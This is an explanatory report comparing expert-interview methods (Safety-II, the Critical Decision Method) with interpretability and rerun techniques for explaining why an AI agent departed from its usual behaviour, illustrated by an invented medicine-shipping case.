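# Whether interpretability tools can recover why an AI system adapted to circumstances

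## Routine success, adaptation and the tools that look inside a model

Interpretability research studies how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Learning from normal work is a safety management practice in which an organisation studies operations that ended well and asks the people who carried them out what they noticed and why they departed from their usual methods. When an AI agent takes over a task from a nurse, a pilot or a dispatcher, it will also sometimes depart from its usual behaviour, often with a good result, but there is no practitioner to interview. It is an open question whether interpretability tools can show what the agent noticed and why it adapted.

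### Why study work that goes well

Most safety management starts from something that went wrong, an approach the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls Safety-I. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper for health care, describes Safety-I as the view that a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, and that accidents happen because an identifiable part, human or technical, failed. Investigators find that part and fix it. The paper's alternative, Safety-II, defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, investigators using Safety-I examine the one failure and leave out the other 9,999 cases.

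On this view, those cases deserve attention because they rarely follow the written rules. Hollnagel and his co-authors distinguish work as imagined, which is what designers and managers think should happen under normal conditions, from work as done, which is what happens in everyday practice as people adjust to the conditions they meet. For example, a hospital emergency department's written workflow assumes enough staff and beds. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) describes how clinicians on a crowded night order tests early, switch between patients while they wait for results, and turn an assessment unit into extra space. These adjustments aren't in the written procedure, but the department would stop functioning without them.

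The central claim of Safety-II is that small adjustments of this kind produce most successes. They also produce some of the failures, because an adjustment is a guess about what the situation needs, made with limited time and information, and the guess is sometimes wrong. So an organisation cannot get rid of these failures by forbidding people to adjust without losing the successes as well.

In aviation the same idea has its own programme, Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations*, which began with a white paper in July 2021. One reason for the programme is that airlines have so few accidents that anyone who learns only from accidents learns slowly. Another is that incident data can't show which conditions are riskier without data on ordinary flights. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) illustrates this with two imaginary sectors of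 airspace. In sector Blue, 70 percent of incidents happen during climb or descent, but aircraft also spend 70 percent of their flight time climbing or descending, so a minute of climb or descent is no more likely to bring an incident than a minute of level flight. In sector Red, 50 percent of incidents happen during climb or descent, which takes up only 10 percent of flight time, so a minute of it is nine times as likely to bring an incident as a minute of level flight. Going by the incident percentages alone, workshop audiences usually pick Blue as the sector with the bigger problem.

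The events relevant to the programme can seem unremarkable. Blajev (2022), in *Learning From All Operations Conceptual Framework*, describes one under the heading of an uneventful event. An aircraft climbs close to the highest altitude it can sustain, and turbulence or a change of wind sets off a stall warning. The crew descends and the flight continues. Blajev then asks whether there is anything to learn from the event, and if so, what and how.

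### What NASA asked pilots and controllers

A NASA team tried to answer that sort of question with interviews. For *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues spoke to 21 airline pilots between flights and 12 tower controllers on a day off. They asked each pilot to describe a specific unplanned or unexpected event from routine flying, and prepared follow-up questions about what the pilot had anticipated, monitored, done in response and learned. Earlier researchers had asked groups of operators how they would handle a hypothetical disturbance. The NASA team asked about real events because people responding to hypotheticals tend to describe how they imagine the work is done rather than how they do it.

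The answers described many things that no incident database records. Pilots listened to other crews on the shared radio frequency and judged from a voice how experienced or stressed the speaker was. They also worked out when they would need to gain extra time. Ten of the 12 controllers estimated that they adapted in this way at least once in every session at their position, and a working day has several sessions. The controllers regarded coping with routine disturbances as simply their job. All 12 had filed incident reports, but none recalled writing one that focused on what had gone well.

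The team also looked for adaptation in recorded flight data. An earlier analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports had found that only 12.4 percent fully followed the published vertical and lateral arrival profiles. The figure shows a gap between work as imagined and work as done, but not whether the other flights were avoiding storms, accommodating slower traffic or flying carelessly. Holbrook and colleagues trained an algorithm on 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet and 500 that were not. They then searched the uneventful flights for moments when the predicted risk of excess speed rose and fell again. In one such flight, the selected speed was unusually high, someone lowered it, the nose came up slightly, and the predicted risk fell.

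So the recording showed what changed and when, but not which cue had prompted the pilot or why the pilot chose this remedy over others that would have worked. The team concluded that it needed people's own accounts to understand the reasons behind actions in the data.

People can also give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own actions. The NASA team acknowledges that memory reconstructs events, and Flight Safety Foundation adds that people cannot observe in themselves much of what shapes their performance. An interview is therefore a high standard for an explanation of an AI agent's action, since human practitioners meet it only in part.

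### The objection from overconfidence

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the whole programme rests on a mistake. In *Safety-III* (2026), she denies that Safety-I was ever the prevailing approach in any industry. Hospitals do not wait for an outbreak before they introduce infection control, and engineers have always put prevention first. She also finds "going right" too vague to guide anyone, since a chemical plant can meet its daily quota while poisoning the river.

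Her objection to learning from success is more fundamental. When losses fail to occur, people conclude that the risk has gone down. Usually only their perception of it has changed, and their new confidence may lead them to act in ways that increase the actual risk. Her example is a patient who gets the wrong medication but comes to no harm. Finding out why the medication reached the patient and redesigning the system so that this can't happen would reduce the hazard, whereas collecting more such harmless cases would not.

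Defenders of Safety-II answer that they never proposed to study success alone. *What Safety-II Isn't*, an essay by a practitioner who has worked on applying the idea in aviation, treats that reading as perhaps the most common misconception and says the approach covers every outcome, from routine work to disasters. Hollnagel and colleagues had themselves recommended combining the two views. Verhagen and colleagues say that Safety-I's strict standardisation suits repeatable, high-volume work, while Safety-II's room for adjustment suits work with many teams or patients with several illnesses at once.

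This reply refutes the charge that Safety-II ignores failure, but it is weaker on results. Verhagen and colleagues concede that studies that develop, test and evaluate an intervention based on Safety-II seem scarce, and Cooper (2022), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, states that no peer-reviewed evidence shows an effect on occupational safety. Leveson's warning about confidence also still stands, and the two camps agree on one point. Flight Safety Foundation says that a bad process can have a good outcome, and Leveson grants that people usually vary their performance for very good reasons. A good outcome is therefore poor evidence of a good decision, and studying a success is useful only if one can find out why the person acted as they did.

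### A parcel that arrived cold

Automation makes this harder. People routinely adapt while they work. Flight Safety Foundation points out that when a machine takes over, the system still has to adapt to changing conditions, but the person who used to do the adapting may no longer be involved. With older automation, the system often stopped adapting altogether. An AI agent, however, can vary its actions with the circumstances.

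An agent consists of a language model (a program that continues text) and software that carries out some of what the model writes, such as a search or a booking, and returns the results as more text. The context is everything the model has as input when it acts (instructions, messages, stored memories, tool results). The transcript is the readable record of one run, including the context, any reasoning the model wrote out and the actions it took.

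The following case is invented. An agent books transport for chilled medicine and normally uses the standard carrier. One evening it books an express courier. The parcel arrives cold, and nobody reports anything. That evening the agent's context held these five lines:

- a forecast of 34 °C
- a note that the depot's cold store is under repair
- a delivery deadline of 9 a.m.
- a remembered complaint
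- a discount on express bookings

Booking the standard carrier is the agent's typical behaviour, meaning what it does most often in comparable cases, stated as a measured rate. The express booking is a departure from it. That departure is an adaptation only if it responds to something in the situation, which has not yet been shown. Each of the five lines is a possible cue, an item in the context that may have led the agent to book express.

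A review process triggered only by incidents will never examine this run. If someone examined it anyway, the lessons for the organisation would depend largely on which cue led to the booking. If it was the heat and the broken cold store together, the agent combined two facts in a way that the booking rules may not cover, and the organisation might want a rule for hot days when the store is closed. If it was the discount, the medicine stayed cold by luck, and a discount on a less suitable service could spoil the next parcel. If it was the complaint, the agent may keep paying for express deliveries in January. The outcome and the context are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which cue the agent acted on.

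### How the agent arrives at a booking

There is one more possibility, which has no counterpart in most interviews: the agent might have booked the express courier by something close to a throw of dice. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given context it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

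p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. The software then samples, which means it draws one token at random with these probabilities. It adds that token to the context and starts again. Suppose the next token is the name of a carrier, only "standard" and "express" have scores high enough to matter, and the score of "standard" is higher by 2. With the same context in every run, the agent books express in about 12 percent of runs at a temperature of 1 and about 2 percent at 0.5. Because each token drawn becomes part of the context for later tokens, a chance difference early in the written reasoning can lead to a different final action.

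A single express booking is therefore weak evidence that anything in the context prompted it. It is more useful to ask whether the five lines made an express booking more likely.

A model computes the scores from the context through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record every activation, which is far more than anyone can record from a pilot's brain. A customer who uses the model through a company's interface usually gets only the text.

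Having the numbers is not enough to understand them. Training sets the operations that produce them, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The numbers also can't simply be looked up one by one, because single units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of content.

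### Reading, intervening and being faithful

Researchers have built several kinds of tool for the job. Attribution scores each part of the context by how much it contributed to the action, so the forecast might score high and the complaint low. Probing trains a small classifier to detect a chosen property in the activations, such as the goods being at risk from heat. Circuit analysis traces which of the model's components influenced which others between the context and the output.

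These tools were developed to answer different questions. Sharkey and colleagues trace many attribution methods to researchers who wanted to know why a model had made one particular decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which includes circuit analysis, asked how a model solves a whole class of problems. An organisation trying to explain one odd booking is asking the older question, but some of the most elaborate tools come from researchers asking the newer one.

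Reading a model means recording its internal state while it runs, whereas intervening means changing a line of the context or an activation and checking whether the action changes too. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes, which read, detect correlations. A model's activations can encode that the evening is hot even if that information doesn't affect its choice of courier.

A plausible explanation convinces people, but it is faithful only if it matches what drove the model. Plausible explanations can be badly wrong because models often solve problems in ways no person would. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Anyone who saw the correct answers would have assumed that the models recognized the shape of the fish.

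The same error could happen with the parcel. "It was hot and the cold store was out of action" is what a sensible dispatcher would have said, and a logistics manager would accept it without checking. If the discount was the deciding factor in the booking, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and anyone using a rule based on it would credit the agent with a precaution it never took.

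## What an interview with a practitioner delivers

If a human dispatcher had booked the express courier, a manager could ask why. Researchers who study expert judgement have a procedure for this called the Critical Decision Method. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying fire officers, and later used it with paramedics, tank platoon leaders and design engineers. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes an interview that goes through the moments in one real event when the person could have acted differently.

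### Choosing the event and telling it

The interviewer first chooses a suitable event. Klein and MacGregor look for a recent one, usually from the past three months, in which experience mattered and a less experienced person might have failed. They avoid fully routine events because they think expertise shows where routine work borders on the unfamiliar. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, add that the interviewee must have personally made decisions that affected the outcome. The event can have ended well. A courier booking is much less serious than the emergencies these researchers usually pick, but the NASA team asked pilots similar questions about small surprises on ordinary flights.

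The interviewee then tells the story from start to finish, with as few interruptions as possible. In one account that Klein and MacGregor reproduce, a fire chief reaches a tanker truck that has overturned on a motorway ramp with a full load of jet fuel. A second tanker stands about fifty feet away. He sees that the burning tank has split lengthwise and is relieved, because a tank broken in half would have been more likely to explode. He calls for a unit that sprays foam and holds his crew back until protective streams of water are in place. He thinks the situation is more or less under control when a storm sewer explodes behind him. He realizes burning fuel has reached the drains and decides this is more than he can supervise, so he calls for another alarm and puts the next chief to arrive in charge of the sewers.

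Next, the interviewer retells the story from notes and asks for corrections. Brown and colleagues advise interviewers to say at the start that they have probably made mistakes, so that the interviewee feels free to point them out. The interviewer and interviewee draw a timeline together and mark the decision points on it. In one study of emergency commanders, the interviewer asked them to imagine a film of the incident and to name the scenes it would need.

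### Probing the decisions

The interviewer now goes along the timeline again and stops at each decision point to ask prepared questions, known as probes. Typical probes include:

- What did you see, hear or smell that helped you decide?
- What were you trying to achieve at this point?
- What else could you have done, and why didn't you do it?
- Which rules were you following, and when did you go beyond them?
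- Did the situation remind you of an earlier one?
- What information would you have liked to have?

No interviewer has to use every probe, and a surprising answer can prompt a new one.

Klein and MacGregor report that experts rarely describe comparing options, so an interviewer who asks what other options they considered is often assuming a comparison that didn't happen. Experts recognise a situation as a type they know, and a usual response comes to mind with it. They look for another response only if that one seems unworkable. For example, a commander who had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass thought of the usual harness and saw that it would not work. He rejected another standard piece of equipment, then thought of a ladder belt, imagined using it and went ahead, without ever comparing the three. Interviewers therefore also ask about options that someone else, especially someone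 less experienced, might have chosen.

In the last pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions. In a study of wildland firefighters, Klein and MacGregor found it especially useful to ask what might have happened if the officer had not acted, because the answers showed what the officer had expected and why the action seemed necessary. Brown and colleagues describe a study in which hospital consultants discussed difficult referrals to intensive care. The interviewer asked how a novice might have behaved, what the consultant would do differently with hindsight, and what advice they would give for a similar case. A novice can have the same information as the expert and still act differently, so the comparison can reveal knowledge that the expert takes for granted.

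Analysts turn the recording into several documents. The incident account is a narrative like the fire chief's. A critical cue inventory lists the information and perceptions the person used. A situation assessment record lists the cues, goals and resulting decisions at each stage. It also marks where new information refined or replaced the goals. The exploding sewer would begin a new stage in the fire chief's record. Klein and MacGregor's inventory listed the cues paramedics used to recognise heart attack victims, sometimes before the standard symptoms appeared, and it became the basis for a training video.

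Burke and Hendry used the method with London Fire Brigade officers in *Decision making on the London incident ground*, and say it yields data on what happened, when, where and why. An agent's transcript already covers most of the what, when and where.

### Forty-one cues from thirty firefighters

*Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* shows how detailed these accounts can be. Researchers interviewed 15 experienced fire officers in the UK and 15 in Nigeria, each for between one and two and a half hours. Every officer described a memorable fire that had tested their expertise. The interviews produced 134 decision points, about 4.5 per officer, and 41 different cues, which the researchers sorted into five types.

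| Type of cue | Number | Examples | How an officer used one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 11 | cracked walls, gas cylinders, a roof that may collapse | Smoke that pours out of an open door and is then sucked back in means that the fire is short of oxygen, so shut the door |
| Nature of the problem | 14 | size of the fire, colour of the smoke, victims' injuries | The room with the most intense heat and the worst damage is where the fire began |
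| Environment | 7 | wind direction, slope of the street, distance to water | The hydrant is far away, so use a hose reel, which needs less water |
| Emotive | 5 | shouts for help, panic, number of passers-by | A crowd calling for help outside the building means that the job is real |
| Command and control | 4 | rank of the officer in charge, height of the building | Five fire engines are at the scene, so a senior officer has to take over |

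Several of the 41 entries are about smoke, because officers distinguished its movement, colour, texture and smell. An officer who explained a retreat by saying "because of the smoke" would have taught a trainee very little. "Because of the weather" would likewise be too coarse an explanation of the express booking.

A list of cues is still not an explanation, because two people can interpret the same cue differently. One British officer took a shouting crowd as a strong sign of a serious fire, while a Nigerian officer warned that crowds sometimes make a small fire look worse than it is. The researchers concluded that experienced officers find it fairly easy to identify cues but harder to work out what the cues imply.

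Interviews can also recover knowledge that nobody has written down. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the visible floors of a building. If she could not see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., she expected pilots to be unable to take off until after lunch. Hoffman remarks that no formal operating procedure would contain such a rule. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* describes an earlier study of 22 experienced neonatal intensive care nurses, who could spot life-threatening infections in infants before a blood test confirmed them. Some of the cues they used had not yet appeared in the nursing literature.

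### The interview checklist

The probes cover seven kinds of information, and an interview also lets the interviewer ask follow-up questions. These eight items form the interview checklist, which this report uses as the standard for any explanation of an agent's action. In the table, an invented experienced dispatcher, who has seen the same five lines as the agent, answers questions about the parcel of chilled medicine.

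| Checklist item | The dispatcher's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. The cues noticed | "The forecast of 34 °C, and the note that the depot's cold store was under repair." |
| 2. What the person took them to mean | "The standard carrier keeps parcels at the depot overnight. Without the cold store, this one would have been warm by morning." |
| 3. The goal or trade-off | "Keep the medicine cold and still deliver by nine. Express costs more even with the discount, and I accepted that." |
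| 4. The alternative passed over | "The standard carrier. A new colleague would have booked it, because it would have met the deadline." |
| 5. What the person expected next | "The courier would collect in the evening and drive straight to the customer, so the parcel would never sit in the depot." |
| 6. What would have changed the decision | "A working cold store. Or a cool night, when the packaging is enough by itself." |
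| 7. Where the knowledge came from | "The store broke down two summers ago and we lost a shipment." |
| 8. The chance to ask follow-up questions | Asked about the remembered complaint: "That was about a late parcel, and this one wasn't going to be late." Asked about the discount: "I saw it, but I'd have paid full price." |

Four of these answers make up a situational explanation, which is what this subject needs most: the cues, what the person took them to mean, the goal, and the conditions under which the person would have acted differently. Those conditions matter a great deal to anyone writing a rule. A manager who knew only the cues might tell staff to book express whenever the forecast is above 30 °C. The dispatcher's sixth answer shows that this rule would waste money whenever the cold store is working.

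The expectation is useful because someone can check it against the courier's records. If the parcel spent the night in a warehouse, the medicine stayed cold for some reason other than the one the dispatcher had in mind. Learning where the dispatcher's knowledge came from helps a manager judge how far to rely on it, since a single lost shipment is weaker support than years of temperature readings.

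The manager uses the other items to get particular facts, and follow-up questions to raise possibilities that the dispatcher left out, such as the complaint and the discount. A written explanation can answer such a question only if its author foresaw it.

### How accurate the accounts are

The dispatcher's remark about the discount may be sincere and still wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their own behaviour and instead name a plausible cause when they explain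 it.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what they are asked to report and when. People can report what they are paying attention to if they speak during the task or straight afterwards. They are much less reliable when asked about something they never attended to, or about a cause they have to infer. On this view, the dispatcher may well remember reading the forecast and wanting the parcel to stay cold, but would have to infer whether the discount changed the decision. Observing the discount's effect would have required living through the same evening without it.

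The Critical Decision Method only partly meets Ericsson and Simon's conditions. Many of its probes ask about things that people did attend to, but only after the event. Klein and MacGregor could not have officers think aloud during the event, because unusual fires are unpredictable and people fighting one are usually unwilling to give a commentary. The fire chief told his story 18 months after the fire. Klein and MacGregor think that memory for such events is quite good even after a year, because they were vivid and people have thought and talked about them since. But retelling can also make a story neater, and people may add reasons they did not have at the time.

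Hindsight bias adds to the problem. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. A dispatcher who knows the medicine arrived cold may remember a vague worry about the heat as a clear judgement that the depot was unsafe.

Another limitation, which Klein and MacGregor concede, is that cues were particularly hard to obtain for decisions made by recognition, because the person was less conscious of them. Officers could name their cues more easily when they had more time to deliberate. So experts are often least able to explain the quick adaptations that make them worth interviewing.

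People also cannot report what they missed. An older psychological theory holds that strong emotion narrows the range of cues people notice. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* found little or no support for it, because none of the officers' accounts suggested that emotion had distracted them from cues, even in 12 incidents with deaths or heavy losses. But an officer who overlooked a cracked wall because people were screaming would not have known to mention it in the interview.

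It is also unclear how much the results depend on who asks the questions and who codes the answers. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US government health research agency AHRQ to the older interview method on which Klein's is based, lists questionable reliability as a disadvantage. It adds that people may not want to take part if their performance might be scrutinised. In the firefighter study, the three researchers agreed on the final coding by discussion, which doesn't show how often they would have agreed working separately. Klein and MacGregor say that interviewees were almost always pleased with the accuracy of the finished reports. This suggests that the reports accurately recorded what interviewees said, but not that the reasons they gave were correct, since the shoppers would presumably have approved an accurate record of their reasons too.

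Brown and colleagues accept that interviewees may forget things or invent a stronger rationale afterwards. They reply that the method is meant to bring out the knowledge and strategies experts use, not to establish exactly what happened, and that how far a researcher treats an account as true depends on the researcher's philosophical position. This defence works for training, because new staff should learn the dispatcher's point about the cold store if it is sound, even if the discount really prompted the booking that evening. But it doesn't help a manager who wants to know why this booking differed from the usual one.

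There is better evidence that interviews yield useful knowledge than that they identify causes. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies of training based on cognitive task analysis, the family of methods that includes Klein's. It found an effect of 0.871 standard deviations, which researchers regard as large. Trainees could hardly gain that much from accounts that contained no useful knowledge. But a cue can be worth teaching even if it didn't cause a particular expert's decision on a particular day.

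### What an interview costs

A study of 31 emergency commanders produced more than 51 hours of recordings, about an hour and 40 minutes per person, and researchers then had to code all of it. The interviewer also needs training and enough knowledge of the work to follow the answers. Brown and colleagues list time and expense among the method's limitations. Even an organisation with human dispatchers could not hold such an interview for every booking, so it would have to choose which departures to ask about.

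The checklist is a useful standard for what an explanation of an AI agent's behavior should cover, but the dispatcher's answers are not ground truth. The dispatcher may be wrong about their own reasons, and even if they are right, the agent may have booked express for a different reason. The sixth item is the easiest to check, because an engineer can give the agent the same context with the cold store working and see which carrier it books, which is not possible with the dispatcher.

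## Finding a departure and choosing what to compare it with

Before an engineer can rerun the express booking, someone has to pick it out from all the others, and a parcel that arrived cold attracts no attention. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that auditors need to trace single actions to their origins even when the whole run succeeds. Software that screens transcripts for unexpected behaviour can help, but whoever sets it up still has to decide what behaviour counts as expected.

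### Three baselines

An engineer can measure the agent's typical behaviour by counting what it did in comparable past cases. Suppose the records contain 1,000 earlier bookings of chilled medicine for next-morning delivery. The agent chose express in 40 of them, or 4 percent, and the standard carrier in nearly all the others. The express booking on the hot evening is therefore a departure.

That rate depends on which cases count as comparable. If the engineer counted only hot evenings when the cold store was shut, express might be the usual choice, and choosing it would no longer count as a departure. Almost any action is typical within a narrow enough class of cases, so it is safer to choose the class before looking at the run.

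Rerunning the agent on the same context gives another baseline. Suppose 30 reruns produce 27 express bookings, 1 standard booking and 2 decisions to hold the parcel in the sender's refrigerator for another day. Express is then typical of this context, though rare across cases. In some experiments for *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), researchers prompted each model 500 times with the same text and chose the most frequent response to explain. That suits a study of what a model usually writes. An organisation investigating a particular delivery has to explain what the agent did that evening, even if the same action would occur only once in 500 runs.

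The organisation can also compare the run with its written procedure. For example, the booking rules might require the cheapest carrier that meets the deadline, and a phone call to the recipient before any chilled parcel leaves. The express booking would then break the cost rule, because the standard carrier would have met the deadline for less money. If the agent never phones anybody, it breaks the phone rule every day, and a count of its past behaviour would not reveal this. But a written procedure can also flag far too much. It would flag most of the arrivals in the flight data that the NASA team cited.

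| Run | Compared with past cases | Compared with reruns of the same context | Compared with the written procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express on the hot evening | Unusual (4 percent) | Usual (27 of 30) | Breaks the rule on cost |
| Standard on the hot evening, after a phone call | Usual carrier | Unusual (1 of 30) | Follows the rules |
| Standard on a mild day, without the phone call | Usual | Usual | Breaks the rule on phoning |

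A standard booking on the hot evening would look ordinary in the records, even though the agent hardly ever makes that choice in that context and the medicine might have spoiled. Only reruns would show that the choice was unusual, and few organisations would think to rerun a case that looks ordinary.

### Response or random draw

A rate of 4 percent can arise in two ways. The agent may have met 40 situations in which it nearly always books express, or it may book express about once in 25 times whatever the situation. In the second case, 30 reruns of the hot evening would give about one express booking. The actual reruns gave 27, which is too many to plausibly be chance. With only 30 runs, the true rate for that evening can only be placed somewhere between about 74 and 97 percent, but even the low end is far above 4 percent.

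So something in that evening's context made an express booking likely, and the departure was a response to it. The reruns don't show which of the five lines was responsible, and the cause might not be one of those lines, since the wording or order of the text can also affect a model. If the reruns had instead given 29 standard bookings and one express, the original booking would probably have been a random draw with no cue behind it to find.

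Reruns are informative only if the engineer has saved the whole context, including memories and tool results, and can still use the same version of the model at the same temperature. At a temperature close to zero, the software almost always picks the highest-scoring token, so all 30 runs may agree even if express scored only slightly higher than the standard carrier.

The engineer also has to decide where in the run to restart. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes each action of an agent as

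a_t = π_θ(· | H_t)

where π_θ is the model and H_t is the history up to step t, including the agent's own earlier reasoning and actions. Suppose the agent had already written that express was safer that night. If the engineer restarts after that sentence, nearly every rerun will book express, whatever led the agent to write it. The restart should come before any reasoning about carriers.

### Facts and foils

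A manager who asks why the agent booked express may want to know why it didn't use the standard carrier, why it didn't hold the parcel, or why it didn't ask a person first. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton defends the view that people explain an event by giving its causes. But any event has many causes, and most of them don't answer the asker's question. Lipton called what happened the "fact" and the alternative the asker compares it with the "foil".

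Lipton's *Making a Difference* discusses an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Lewis wanted to be somewhere he had good friends. That was a cause of his going to Monash, but it doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford, because he had good friends at both. An invitation from Monash does explain the choice, as long as Oxford didn't also invite him. Lipton's general rule, the Difference Condition, is that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the foil, the alternative that didn't happen.

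In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 publications, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2017) writes that people mostly want an explanation when something surprises them, and that whatever they had expected becomes the foil. A contrast also makes the answer shorter, because the explainer can leave out every cause that the two alternatives share. But people often leave the foil unstated and rely on the listener to guess it. Miller also cites two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that some questions have no foil. In their view, people sometimes just want to know how an event came about, and a good answer then has to give an unbroken chain of causes.

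The choice of baseline therefore affects the choice of foil. A manager who has seen the past bookings expected the agent to use the standard carrier and wants to know why it didn't. An engineer looking only at the reruns would see that holding the parcel was the most common alternative and might ask why the agent didn't do that.

People are also selective about which differences they mention. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people treat an abnormal condition as the cause. Earlier models had assumed that people look for whatever regularly varies with the effect. Miller illustrates Hilton and Slugoski's account with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals are a better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch and faulty seals are not.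 In the parcel case, the deadline is like the oxygen, since every booking in the comparison class has one, and the broken cold store is like the faulty seals.

Later experiments in *Attribution in conversational context* supported the abnormal conditions account, but Cheng and Novick (1991) proposed a rival. It distinguishes causes from background conditions by whether they vary with the effect across a "focal set", the events that the context of the question implies. The two accounts agree about the parcel. If the focal set is the 1,000 bookings, the deadline counts as background because it hardly varies. It could count as a cause if the set also includes parcels that nobody needed urgently.

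A rule can also define what counts as normal. In one experiment Miller describes, people read about a man who made several stops on his way home. When asked to name causes of what followed, they were more likely to choose stops they considered inappropriate, such as buying a burger. Similarly, a reader who knows the booking rules may focus on the broken rule about cost.

These findings describe which explanations people give and accept. They can help an engineer choose a foil and list possible causes, but they don't show which of those causes affected the model. The discount and the remembered complaint may be just as unusual as the repair to the cold store.

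### What the deadline explains

Lipton says the ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself in a world where the effect didn't occur. An engineer can come close to this with an agent by removing one line from the saved context and running the agent again.

Suppose the engineer removes the 9 a.m. deadline and runs the agent 30 more times. It books express 10 times, books the standard carrier twice and holds the parcel 18 times. Express bookings have fallen from 27 to 10, so the deadline looks like a major reason for the booking. The standard carrier would also have met the deadline, though, so this result doesn't show that the agent should book express whenever a parcel is due by 9 a.m.

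A measure from Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, avoids this mistake by including the foil:

δ = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact / (q_fact + q_foil)

Here p is the probability of an outcome with the factor present, and q is its probability with the factor removed. Each fraction is the fact's share of the runs that ended in either the fact or the foil, which excludes all other outcomes. Counts from the reruns can replace the probabilities.

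| Express compared with | With the deadline | Without the deadline | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard carrier | 27/28 = 96% | 10/12 = 83% | 13 points |
| Holding the parcel | 27/29 = 93% | 10/28 = 36% | 57 points |

The deadline explains why the agent didn't hold the parcel, but not why it passed over the standard carrier, because the agent clearly favours express over standard with or without the deadline. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) has a simpler example with the same structure. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

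The 13-point drop is somewhat uncertain because it depends on only three standard bookings. If the deadline had no effect on the choice between the two carriers, chance would still produce a drop at least this large about one time in five. For the choice between express and holding, that probability is below one in 100,000. The small drop also looks bigger as a change in odds, from 27 to 1 down to 5 to 1. A few hundred reruns would show whether the deadline also has a modest effect on the choice of carrier.

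Jacovi and colleagues tested their measure on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. One classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies. When the researchers masked names and pronouns in biographies that it had labelled "paralegal", its preference for "paralegal" over "attorney" fell by 10.5 points on average, while its preference for "paralegal" over "composer" fell by about 0.02 points. In that dataset, 9 percent of paralegals and 62 percent of attorneys were men. The classifier was using demographic clues mainly to separate two similar professions, and anyone who tested it only with "composer" as the foil would have missed this.

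### Subtracting one score from another

Counting reruns works when there are only a few possible actions. To find out how individual words in the context affected a particular token, researchers usually work with the scores that the model computes for each token before the software draws one. It follows from the formula for sampling that

ln(p_fact / p_foil) = (z_fact − z_foil) / T

where z is a token's score and T is the temperature. The difference between the two scores therefore determines how likely the fact is relative to the foil, and the rest of the vocabulary has no effect on it.

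Ordinary attribution divides up z_fact among the parts of the context, whereas contrastive attribution divides up the difference z_fact − z_foil. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted several existing methods in this way. The simplest erases one part of the input, i, and recomputes both scores:

S(i) = [z_fact(x) − z_fact(x without i)] − [z_foil(x) − z_foil(x without i)]

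Suppose erasing the deadline lowers the scores of "express" and "standard" by 2 each and leaves the score of "hold" unchanged. Ordinary attribution for "express" gives the deadline a score of 2. Contrastive attribution gives it 0 when the foil is "standard" and 2 when the foil is "hold".

Erasure requires another run of the model for every part of the input. A cheaper method uses the gradient, which estimates how the difference would respond to a small change in x_i, the list of numbers that represents input token i:

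S(i) = ∇_{x_i}(z_fact − z_foil) · x_i

In Yin and Neubig's example, the language model GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient attribution gave most of the credit to "from", which helps explain why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next but not which verb. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" raised the score of "barking", and with "walking" as the foil, "stop" did.

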